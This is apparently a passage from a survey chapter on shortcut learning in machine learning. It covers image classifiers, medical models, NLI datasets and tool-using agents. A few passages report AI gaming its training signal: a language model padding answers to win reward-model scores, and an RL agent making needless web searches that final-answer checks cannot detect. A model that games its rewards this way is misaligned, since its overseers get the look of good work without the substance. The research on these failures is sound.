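Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. But their tests suppressed shape more strongly than texture. They measured that the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture in the images, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. Part of the gap between 80 and 28 percent may reflect that difference, and shuffling also adds artificial edges between tiles. It is safer to compare people and networks on the same altered images. When the filter reduced texture, the network with basic training lost about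 20 percent of its accuracy, and people lost about 2 percent. So the network depended on texture more than people did, although texture was not its main cue.

Kim and colleagues built another test from cleaner images, some showing only a shape and others only a texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This result supports Burgert and colleagues, but the new test measures how well a network recognizes each cue on its own, not which cue it follows when the two conflict.

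The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a pattern as texture if its statistics are the same across the image, so a picture full of bottles is a "bottle texture" even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognizes objects from small pieces and makes too little use of how the pieces are arranged.

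Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the recognition of whole shapes directly. They generated pairs of images that arrange the same 16 square tiles into different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognizes both, so ignoring texture is not enough, and random guessing among the nine categories would get about one pair in 81 right. A vision transformer trained on labels got 23.6 percent of pairs right. Another of the same size, trained to match images with text, got 77.8 percent, although the two had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised shape bias, barely improved this score. A higher shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become worse at using texture without becoming better at recognizing whole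 shapes.

A narrower version of the original claim still holds. Older networks with basic training used fine detail more than people do, in large part because of their training data and methods. The stronger claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature has not held up, although *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still starts from it. The paper's results show why texture is not always a spurious feature. A network modified to favor shape gained 3.1 points on sketches but lost 26.5 on dog breeds, where the coat helps distinguish the classes.

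### Animals in unfamiliar places

Backgrounds are easier to classify as spurious because they lie outside the object. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied them with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph whatever moves in front of them. Each camera's background hardly changes, so a network can learn which animals go with which view. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of those places. It misclassified 19.1 percent of the animals in new images from the same ten places and 41.0 percent in images from nine other places, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar.

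Background may not explain the whole difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals and trained again, the error still rose from 8.1 percent at familiar locations to 19.6 percent at new ones. Cropping removed most of the scenery and about halved the gap in percentage points, but the relative increase was larger than before. Crops still contain some background, and new locations also differ in lighting, viewing angle and camera type. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that error rises at new locations than that the model relies on a shortcut.

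Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them into other scenes. Pasting leaves rough edges, which could lower accuracy on their own, so the researchers compared two sets of pasted images. In one, the new background came from a picture of the same class, such as an insect pasted onto the leaf from another insect picture. In the other, the background came from a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on nine broad classes scored 89.9 percent on the first set and 75.6 percent on the second. Both sets have the same pasting faults, so the 14.3-point difference is the effect of a misleading background.

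Networks trained on image backgrounds alone, with the object removed, reached roughly 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Ordinary networks classified about 35 percent of the test images correctly only with the help of the background. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure comes from a deliberate search for the worst-case background, so it does not predict how often a network would fail in use.

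When Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the training set sixteenfold, more data of the same kind raised accuracy but left the gap between the two pasted sets almost unchanged. Training on random backgrounds, which removed the correlation, nearly eliminated the gap but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. More accurate ImageNet models tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone, which suggests that a network can learn more about backgrounds and still be misled by them less often.

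Newer models still depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes and tested 35 models, including vision transformers and the image-text model CLIP. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. When they removed the object, six representative models still picked the right class out of 1,000 in 13.3 percent of pictures on average. The decline in accuracy was steady when they measured relatedness using the internal weights of image classifiers, but the curve had a different shape when they used a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related.

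### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Xiao and colleagues could randomize the background because they already suspected that models relied on it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens when images contain a second shortcut that engineers have not addressed. They composed images of city and country cars in which both the background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually matched the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other.

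Gradient starvation is one plausible explanation. Once the network can no longer rely on the background, the training examples again drive it to learn another feature, and the extra object may be easier to learn than the car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edited images covers only some of them.

### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

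The place where a medical image was made can predict the diagnosis better than anything in the patient's body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the other two.

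Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule could score well on the combined collection while ignoring the lungs, by giving every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. About 92 percent of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others come from NIH. The rule therefore orders 0.92 × 0.80, or about 73 percent, of the pairs correctly. About another 25 percent are ties, because both images come from the same hospital. The rule's AUC is about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861.

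A network could easily apply such a rule, since a network trained to recognize the hospital was right on more than 99.9 percent of images. A pneumonia detector trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

That drop could have other causes, so the researchers also varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the detector did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the training hospitals. With unequal rates, its score on the training hospitals' test images rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop alone, because the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted the disease and left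 the task the same.

The first COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. Developers often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a detector could get the diagnosis right by recognizing the collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt detectors of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The AUC was close to 1 on held-out images from the same collections, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers also trained a second network to alter an X-ray until it looked positive or negative, and it changed such markings along with the lungs. The detectors may also have learned some real signs of disease, since they still performed better than chance on images from other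 hospitals.

Some drops in performance are harder to explain. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second group's images extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients or the disease may have changed.

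### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink in a photograph indicates that a doctor was already worried. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a commercial network for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They compared images of 107 harmless lesions and 23 melanomas with and without ink. Adding ink increased the number of harmless lesions that the network wrongly flagged from 17 to 58.

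The experiment compared the same lesions with and without ink markings, so differences between hospitals or patients cannot explain the result. The ink made the network more likely to classify a lesion as melanoma, whether or not it was harmless. When the researchers cropped the marked images to remove the ink, the network correctly classified 97.2 percent of the harmless lesions. The sample of melanomas was too small to draw firm conclusions about missed cancers, but the network detected all 23 when they were marked and 22 when they were not.

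### Pathology foundation models

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images to provide representations for many later tasks. In the chest X-ray experiment of Kauffmann and colleagues, such a representation still responded to written annotations, although the breadth of the training images might be expected to dilute the peculiarities of any one hospital.

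De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found a similar problem in ten models for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which gives their images a recognizable style. For each image, the researchers identified the other images that the model represented as most similar, then compared how much tissue type and medical center influenced that similarity. All ten models strongly encoded the medical center. Tissue type had the greater influence in only one model, and by a small margin.

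Encoding the center does no harm if the final classifier ignores it, but de Jong and colleagues found that misclassified images tended to receive the label of other images from the same center. The conditions that misled the pneumonia detectors therefore persist in these models, although the size of the error depends on the task and on how strongly center and diagnosis correlate in its data.

Color can carry this information. Burgert and colleagues found that removing color substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical collections they tested but made little difference on ordinary photographs. Color can also be a real sign of disease in stained tissue or on skin, so removing it would discard a core feature along with the laboratory's style.

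### Asthma and other traces of treatment

Clinical records contain a less visible shortcut because they reflect treatment as well as illness. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the 1990s, in which a project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which consisted of human-readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

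The rule would score well on a held-out test, since the test patients had received the same care, but it would fail in its intended use. The records show the risk of patients with asthma when doctors treat them aggressively, whereas the hospital needed to know their risk if it sent them home. The project's neural network was the most accurate model, but nobody could inspect what it had learned, and the team judged it too dangerous to use. The team found the problem before any patient was exposed to it, so there was no measured drop in performance at a new site.

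Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that is nearly as accurate as less readable methods and can still be checked by a doctor. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, with some terms for pairs:

log-odds of death = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In this model, each f is a curve or table that a person can plot. On records of 14,199 patients, the model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with a history of heart disease or chest pain. A doctor can correct the asthma term directly. Deleting asthma from the records would be less reliable, because the model might recover the same pattern from related entries, just as an image network can switch from one visual shortcut to another.

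Hospitals have since used a model with a comparable weakness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied a widely used commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognized the illness, the AUC fell to about chance. Orders for tests and drugs enter the record once a doctor suspects sepsis, so a model can appear to predict the illness by detecting the doctor's response to it. Such a model can score well on past records without giving doctors a useful warning.

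## Surface cues in language models and tool-using agents

Collections of text contain traces of the people who wrote them, much as the sepsis model's hospital records contained traces of what doctors had done. A language model can use those traces instead of the meaning of the text. Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The model receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis. The right label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither.

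### Traces of the crowd workers

For two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise they were shown. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should do little better than guessing. It was right on 67.0 percent of SNLI and 53.9 percent of MultiNLI, while always giving the most common label would score about 35 percent on either dataset.

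It could do this because the workers' habits left regularities that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, so words such as "nobody" and "never" indicate that label. They made neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses in SNLI also tended to be long and entailed ones short, so length was another cue. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment for the caption about the two dogs.

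Gururangan and colleagues then tested three full NLI models, which saw the premise as well as the hypothesis. The best scored 93.4 percent on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7 percent on the rest. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, and the gap supports this. But a model that used only artifacts would have failed on nearly all of the second group, where the artifacts point to the wrong label, so the models must also have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

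Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across the labels.

### Word overlap

Other shortcuts use both sentences but ignore how the words fit together. Consider two premises for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge":

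| Premise | Correct label | Label from word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | entailment | entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | not entailment | entailment |

A model that checks only for shared words when judging whether a premise implies a hypothesis will give the same answer for any two premises that contain every word of the hypothesis, even if only one implies it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built from templates for sentences with this kind of overlap. HANS tests whether models assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words, any unbroken stretch of its text, or any complete phrase or clause within it. The last assumption would lead a model to infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

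Training on MultiNLI encourages models to adopt these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a second shortcut for those examples and keep the word-overlap rule.

BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84 percent on MultiNLI's own test after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of that one task. On the HANS examples where the three rules give the wrong answer, it scored 16, 4 and 16 percent, although guessing would give 50. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, averaging 76 percent, but they did about equally well on both labels, so they were probably not following the three rules.

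When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like sentences to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to about 100 percent. To check whether it had memorized the templates, they left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It did well on some of them. But when the only added passive sentences were non-entailments, it got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned to label all passives as non-entailments.

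The original weakness is still easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training averaged 9.5, 1.4 and 5.3 percent on the same three kinds of example. Of the corrections that preserved accuracy on entailments, the best raised these averages to 55.5, 19.3 and 34.7 percent. The standard deviation of the word-overlap score across three training runs was as large as its mean.

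### An argument test that fell to chance

The third of these older results uses the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two unstated assumptions connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

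Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT on choosing which of two assumptions completes an argument. Its best run scored 77 percent, three points below untrained people. It scored up to 71 percent when it saw only the two assumptions, without the argument. One cue was the word "not". Only one of the two assumptions contained it in 64 percent of the questions, and in those questions that assumption was correct 61 percent of the time.

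Niven and Kao removed this advantage by adding a copy of every question with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. A model that ignores the claim chooses the same assumption in both versions and gets exactly one right. BERT averaged 50 percent on this test and never exceeded 53 percent. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which is fair for this task. But the training set had only 1,210 examples, so the result doesn't establish what BERT could have learned from better data.

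### Current models on the old datasets

These results come from small models fine-tuned on one dataset, but people now usually give a large language model an instruction without training it for the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The models scored between 67 and 89 percent on MultiNLI and between 51 and 78 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

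To look for shortcuts, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score with nouns − chance)

R was between 36 and 70 on MultiNLI and between 14 and 29 on ANLI for the seven language models that answer directly. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had about the same R on both datasets.

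A model might do well on damaged MultiNLI questions because it saw the originals during training. To test this, the researchers collected 316 new examples, some imitating MultiNLI and others avoiding its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", the seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the examples that avoided the cues. Memorization can't explain either result, because the examples were new. However, the examples that avoided the cues also had longer hypotheses, and a single volunteer had checked most of the full set.

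With the sentences intact, the models scored 93 to 98 percent on the cue-free examples, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the familiar cues, which older models often could not do. The noun experiment removes most of the useful information and tests how a model guesses from what remains. A careful person might also guess "contradiction" on seeing "never". The experiment is therefore good evidence that current models have learned the cues, but weaker evidence that they depend on them in ordinary use.

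### Cues in prompts, and rewards for length

Language models often prefer one answer word regardless of the question, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that this preference grows when the input is damaged. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of them, compared with 52 percent when the questions were intact. Its raw answers retained only 22 percent of the advantage over guessing that it had on intact questions. This rose to 49 percent when the researchers subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest, which suggests that the preference caused about a third of the apparent loss.

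Worked examples in the prompt can also mislead a model, because a few examples do not show which of their shared features matters. If every positive film review among them is about a comedy and no negative one is, genre fits the labels as well as opinion does. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that spurious correlations between concepts and labels are widespread in such examples and in fine-tuning data.

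Length, a cue in SNLI, can also become a cue when developers train models on human preferences. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters may choose them more often. A reward model can then predict held-out ratings fairly well by giving longer answers higher scores, and the language model can raise its score by padding. This training creates a distribution shift, because the reward model now has to score answers whose extra length adds nothing useful.

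### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A language model can use grammar as a cue for subject matter. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Its opening example is a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

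The controlled experiment used three sizes of the open model OLMo-2, fine-tuned on facts about places, people, organizations and creative works, with a separate template for each type of fact. The largest model completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in the template it had seen them in, and 40 percent in a template from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same.

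But random words with the right parts of speech brought accuracy down to 13 percent, so the model was not relying on the template alone, and the "Quickly sit" example is not typical. The researchers also worded every template neutrally, such as "X is associated with Y", to avoid giving away the subject. The template may therefore have been the clearest sign of which fact to supply, so using it was partly reasonable.

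Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on classifying the sentiment of short messages. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o answered correctly 69 percent of the time with templates they counted as familiar and 36 percent with the others. They didn't know which templates GPT-4o had seen, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. That choice guarantees some of the gap, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close paraphrase. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they tested no reasoning models. They also found that a request's sentence pattern can affect whether a model refuses it.

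### Confident guesses that detectors miss

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the chosen words or different answers when someone repeats the question. Wang and colleagues show how a spurious correlation can cause these detectors to fail.

Researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the researchers drew it at random. When ρ was 0, surnames gave a model no information about an unfamiliar person's attributes, and some detectors worked well. As ρ rose to 0.9, most of them failed.

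At that setting a surname is usually a good guide, so high confidence in the guess is justified on average. But the detector relies on confidence to distinguish remembered facts from guesses, and confidence no longer separates the two. Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With a stronger correlation, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about. Enlarging the models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

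The researchers could not adjust ρ in finished models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so they measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Answers were more confident and consistent when this overlap was higher. The researchers could run the full set of detectors on two smaller models, and most of the detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the highest overlap. These results agree with the controlled experiment but are weaker evidence, since those questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

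### Learning to search for the wrong reason

In all these cases the shortcut affects the answer. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions such as searching the web or running code, can also learn a shortcut for choosing its actions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded attempts more likely. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematical ones, which usually call for Python code. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

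In each training run, they attached one cue to all the questions of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a source label reading WEB_INDEX_742, the tag REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of them indicated whether a question really needed a search. After training with a cue on the factual questions, the researchers gave the agent mathematical questions with and without it. These were the results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that the agent had not trained on:

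| Cue | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Difference in points | Accuracy with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX_742 | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| REFERENCE | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer markers | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | 81.6% / 93.4% |

An agent trained without any cue searched only 1.4 points more often when it saw the WEB_INDEX label, so the label's wording alone does not explain the effect.

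Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a code notebook, to the mathematical questions. The agent did not learn to run unneeded Python on factual questions to a comparable degree. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 percent. They conclude that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

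The cues might have differed in strength, so the researchers swapped them. Search cues on the mathematical questions still did not clearly increase unneeded Python use, and programming cues on the factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut therefore seems to require both a tool the agent uses well and a cue whose meaning suits that tool. The claim about competence still rests on one tool that the agent learned to use and one that it did not. Training the same agent until it also mastered the mathematical questions would test this claim more directly.

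The effect also required a strong correlation. When the answer markers always accompanied factual questions in training, unneeded searches on harder mathematical questions rose by 21.7 points. They rose by 11.7 points when the markers accompanied factual questions 80 percent of the time, and did not rise at 70 percent.

### Why a test of the final answer misses it

If p is the share of attempts in which the agent searches, its expected reward on a question is

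p × P(correct | search) + (1 − p) × P(correct | no search)

Suppose the agent solves a word problem 84 percent of the time whether or not it searches, because it ignores the search results. Its expected reward is then 0.84 whether p is 0.01 or 0.40, so a test of final answers can't detect the change. Further training on such problems would not correct it either, because the training method compares several attempts at the same question, and those with a needless search earn as much reward as those without.

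The WEB_INDEX result is close to this case, because searching rose by 39 points while accuracy changed by 1.4 points. With the answer markers, accuracy fell by almost 12 points, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem, but not that the agent was searching unnecessarily. Detecting the unnecessary searches requires recording the agent's intermediate decisions and comparing them with and without the cue.

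Yang and colleagues' remedy was to score those decisions during training. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and every unnecessary one cost the agent half a point:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

This reduced the WEB_INDEX effect on GSM8K from 39.2 points to zero, and accuracy with the cue rose to 92.8 percent. The researchers report this only for mathematical questions, where the agent should never search. An agent that had become reluctant to search would do equally well on these questions, so the remedy also needs to be tested on factual ones. The study was also small, with artificial cues and a single run of 30 training steps on 1,000 questions for each result.

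An agent's memory can also supply misleading cues. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested agents that store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. In one set of simulated household tasks, a memory system raised an agent's success rate from 51.9 to 86.2 percent. When the researchers set up misleading associations produced by a hidden common cause, the agent acted on them in 7.3 percent of cases without the memory system and 77.4 percent with it. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because an agent without memory has no stored records to mislead it. But the agent also saves its new actions to memory, so one bad retrieval can affect later decisions even if the agent gets the current task right.

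## Underspecification and the many models that fit equally well

The agent that searched unnecessarily earned the same reward as one that did not, so training could not select for either habit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same i.i.d. score. This is harmless if the models also behave alike on other data. But if they behave differently after a distribution shift, engineers cannot use the i.i.d. score to identify the good ones, and they get whichever model the procedure happens to produce.

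Most large networks are at least weakly underspecified. Maier, Maier and David (2025) observe in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that far more functions fit a finite dataset than are truly optimal, which is as much a problem for an agent's goals as for a classifier's features. But we cannot infer from the number of possible models how differently the ones that training produces will behave.

D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same i.i.d. error. Yet a small constant shift of the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, can triple that error and leave the other's nearly unchanged. The calculation shows that networks with nearly equal i.i.d. error can have different weaknesses. It does not show how often an ordinary shift would expose them, because this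 shift is the worst case for one of the networks.

### Structural conflict

Many shortcuts have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. In a structural conflict, the model with the best possible i.i.d. score has to use the spurious feature. Their example is ink on suspicious moles. A doctor who marks a mole may know things the photograph doesn't show, so the ink adds information, and a model that ignored it would score worse on the i.i.d. test.

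When a task is underspecified, some model with a near-best i.i.d. score also works after the shift, but nothing in training selects it. D'Amour and colleagues think this is common in perception, where the object alone often contains enough information to determine the label. Removing a spurious feature lowers the i.i.d. score if there is a structural conflict, but need not lower it if the task is only underspecified.

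Retraining helps distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. If engineers train the same model several times and change only the random choices, a structural conflict should produce the same defect in every copy. When the task is underspecified, the copies can have equal i.i.d. scores but behave differently on a stress test, which is an evaluation designed to check behavior that the i.i.d. test does not cover.

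Divergence among the copies is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is weaker evidence of a conflict, because simplicity bias can lead all the copies to the same shortcut even when the data would allow another rule. This happened with the stacked images of Shah and colleagues.

### One growth rate, several epidemics

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with a standard model of epidemics that has only two unknown numbers. It divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious:

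dS/dt = −β(S/N)I

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, a transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day, and a transmission rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days gives the same growth rate, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

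The peaks of these two epidemics are very different. Let s and i be the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(βDs)

At the start s is about 1 and i about 0, and integrating from there gives

i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD)

Infections stop rising when dI/dt = 0, which happens at s = 1/(βD). Writing R₀ for βD, the number of people an early case infects in total, and substituting gives the peak:

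i_peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| Transmission rate β | Infectious days D | Early growth per day | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 40% |

D'Amour and colleagues fitted the parameters by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Some fits matched the early counts equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. A wrong model of the disease can't explain this disagreement, because the researchers generated the data from the same equations they fitted.

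More case counts from the same early weeks would add little. Measuring how long patients remain infectious would fix D, and the growth rate would then determine β. Epidemiologists use such outside data to constrain real forecasts.

### Fifty copies of an image network

For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines choices such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The stress tests were distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation across copies:

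| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Contrast distorted | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Brightness distorted | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On pixelated images, a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 24.5 percent, and a copy equally far below it about 14.9 percent. A copy's i.i.d. score barely helped to predict how well it would do on a distortion, and its score on one distortion was little help in predicting its scores on the others.

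The size of the effect depends heavily on the test, and it is small for brightness and ObjectNet. Because a small spread could be due to chance, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the copies would differ on ObjectNet if errors fell on them at random. For ResNet-50, random errors would be very unlikely to produce a spread as large as the one they observed (p = 0.002), but the spread on ordinary ImageNet images was consistent with chance (p = 0.20).

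Models with equal accuracy can also disagree about individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary test images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6 and 25 percent.

### Medical models and sampling noise

The same protocol produced less clear-cut results in medicine, where test sets are smaller. Ten copies of a model that detects eye damage from diabetes differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the i.i.d. test. Scores vary more on small samples, and the unseen camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the main test. D'Amour and colleagues accounted for the difference in sample size and still found the extra variation hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also assigned similar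 probabilities to similar cases from the four familiar cameras, but their probabilities differed on cases from the fifth.

The evidence from a model of skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the model varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. To check whether this was because the groups were small, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again in the random groups. The variation in three of the four skin types was consistent with noise. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, but at least one of four independent tests would give a value that low by chance about one time in nine. They present the result as exploratory.

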